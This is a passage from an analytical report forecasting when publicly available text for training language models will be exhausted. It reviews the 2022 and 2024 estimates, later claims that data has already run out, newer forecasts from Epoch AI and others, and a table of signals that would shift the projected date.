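| 2024 | Training sets reach about 150 trillion tokens by now | One disclosed total of 150 trillion; otherwise 45 trillion |
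| 2024 | Text runs out by 2025 if developers overtrain a hundredfold | They did not overtrain that much |
| 2024 | Text runs out around 2028, 80% interval 2026 to 2032 | Still open |

The 2022 forecast for high-quality text deserves little credit for being right, because developers switched to filtered web pages and the expected shortage did not follow. In 2024, the researchers revised their median to 2028, more than two years after the end of their earlier 90% interval. The definition of usable text had changed more than the inputs had. Any interval calculated from the inputs alone, including the one above, is probably too narrow, because it leaves out changes in that definition.

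Compute is the part of the 2024 forecast most likely to fall behind schedule. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out in 2028, when training runs reached about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists used a hundredth of that. Unless a developer has already trained a much larger model in private, compute would have to grow tenfold in each of the next two years to reach the projected level by the end of 2028. Developers could still use up the text by then with less compute if they trained models on more tokens per parameter.

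Press accounts often simplified these forecasts. Fortune (2024) described the 2022 paper as predicting a cutoff in 2026, although the paper's median was 2024 and its summary gave the date as "before 2026". Palazzolo, in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, described the same work as forecasting that high-quality text would probably run out within the year, after which language models might "hit a quality wall".

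### Claims that the data has already run out

Several prominent people have since said that it did. In January 2025 Elon Musk said AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge "basically last year", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. He expected models to write essays and grade themselves instead, but thought it would be hard to tell real answers from invented ones. A year later, *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, in the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제, reported that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever considered the internet almost exhausted as a source of data. It also cited Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University, who argued that models had been trained on most of the public web and that adding more data brought sharply lower returns.

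Models improved quickly after these claims. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) to 154 in November 2025 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro). That rise is about as large as the gap between o1 and the version of GPT-4o released a month before it. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and noted that the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

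This record counts against predictions of a standstill, but it doesn't show that text was plentiful. Forethought thinks a shortage of good web data did slow progress in 2025, and that reinforcement learning compensated for it. The size of the slowdown is unknown because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with more good data.

The claims also refer to different stocks of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and describes training sets as approaching that limit. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the estimate must either cover a narrower category of text than developers use or be out of date. The best educational pages can reasonably be described as "already exhausted", but the combined model gives about a 4% chance that this is true of all usable text.

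The most recent claim, from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), is more careful. AI100 asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the November 2026 panel wrote that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that compute for frontier models cost too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. In the loop, smarter algorithms would delay exhaustion by raising e if they save text, and more time to reason would delay it by lowering f if developers train models to reason with reinforcement learning.

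### Newer forecasts

Most forecasts since June 2024 address questions other than when data will run out. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 under each of several constraints, including power, chips and data. It found that chip production would probably allow a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. At the baseline's ratios, that run would need 3,000 trillion tokens, almost eight times the effective stock, so on these assumptions text would run short long before chips did. Epoch AI also projected that the indexed web would grow by 50% by 2030, whereas the baseline assumes no growth. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI treated data as the most uncertain constraint and thought images, video and audio could triple the supply. Tripling the supply would add 1.8 years to the baseline, but no experiment has yet established how much text those sources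 can replace.

In its 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI starts from the expectation that compute will keep growing and treats data as a requirement that developers will have to meet. It reports that training sets grow 2.7-fold a year and expects the largest models of 2030 to use a thousand times the compute of those in 2025, whereas the baseline loop reaches only about 120 times by December 2030. Epoch AI argues that human-provided data can grow much more slowly than compute if models generate their own material for reasoning training. In the loop, this corresponds to a falling f, but the report's summary gives no yearly rate for the fall.

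Forethought's analysis gives no date either. It divides data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage, where coverage means knowledge and skills that the existing data does not contain. Forethought expects shortages to slow AI progress without stopping it, mainly because AI systems that do AI research could find a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. In the loop, that would be a sudden jump in e, which no trend from past methods could predict. Forethought also describes an opposing effect, which it calls a paradigm tax. Models can work with today's methods partly because people have written so much about them, and a new method would have no such literature.

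In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue is more pessimistic about coverage, arguing that even perfect data efficiency cannot supply knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as how an organisation really does its work. The essay estimates that AI companies pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data and forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. At $3,400 per million tokens, the low estimate for newly written prose, $100 billion would buy 29 trillion tokens of general text and delay the baseline date by only five months. But willdepue expects much of the money to go to private records, expert work and tasks, where token counts are a poor measure of value.

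The combined model's main omission is coverage. A single total can show a surplus of hundreds of trillions of tokens even when AI models lack examples of a particular job. A forecaster could run the loop separately for each subject or language, with its own U and D, but nobody has estimated either for most subjects.

### Signs that would move the date

Each of these observations would update one input. The last column shows the effect on the baseline date of October 2029.

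| Sign | Input | Example and effect |
|---|---|---|
| A developer discloses a much larger training set | D | 300 trillion tokens today: May 2027 |
| A developer discloses a larger training run | C | 2 × 10^27 FLOP today: 14 months earlier |
| New open models use more tokens per active parameter | rho | Twice the ratio: 7 months earlier |
| Reinforcement learning takes more of the compute | f | Pretraining share falls to 25%: 7 months later |
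| Someone recounts the web's usable pages | U | Twice the human text: 14 months later |
| Large runs show how much repeats are worth | m | Value of 2 instead of 3: 8 months earlier |
| Blocked or AI-written pages displace human text | growth of U | Loss of 10% a year: 5 months earlier |
| Rewriting works on trillions of tokens without a stronger teacher | g | Ceiling of 0.5: 4 months later |
| Successive years' methods need less of the same text | growth of e | 1.2-fold a year: 6 months later |
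| Developers buy ordinary prose in bulk | price response | 29 trillion new tokens: 5 months later |

The most useful signs are also becoming harder to see. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most compute-intensive models, so forecasters have to infer D from compute and from the smaller models of open developers.

Evidence about supply is easier to find but needs careful interpretation. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI wrote just over half of newly published online content at the start of 2025, well above the shares that crawl-based studies found. Even if the estimate is right, it matters only for the growth of U. Licensing deals, such as the one that the New York Times signed with Amazon in May 2025, show demand for particular sources but are weak evidence of the price of general text.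 China's plan to build national datasets by 2028, which Stan describes, could add to U for Chinese, but only if outside developers get access and the datasets contain text that those developers do not already have.
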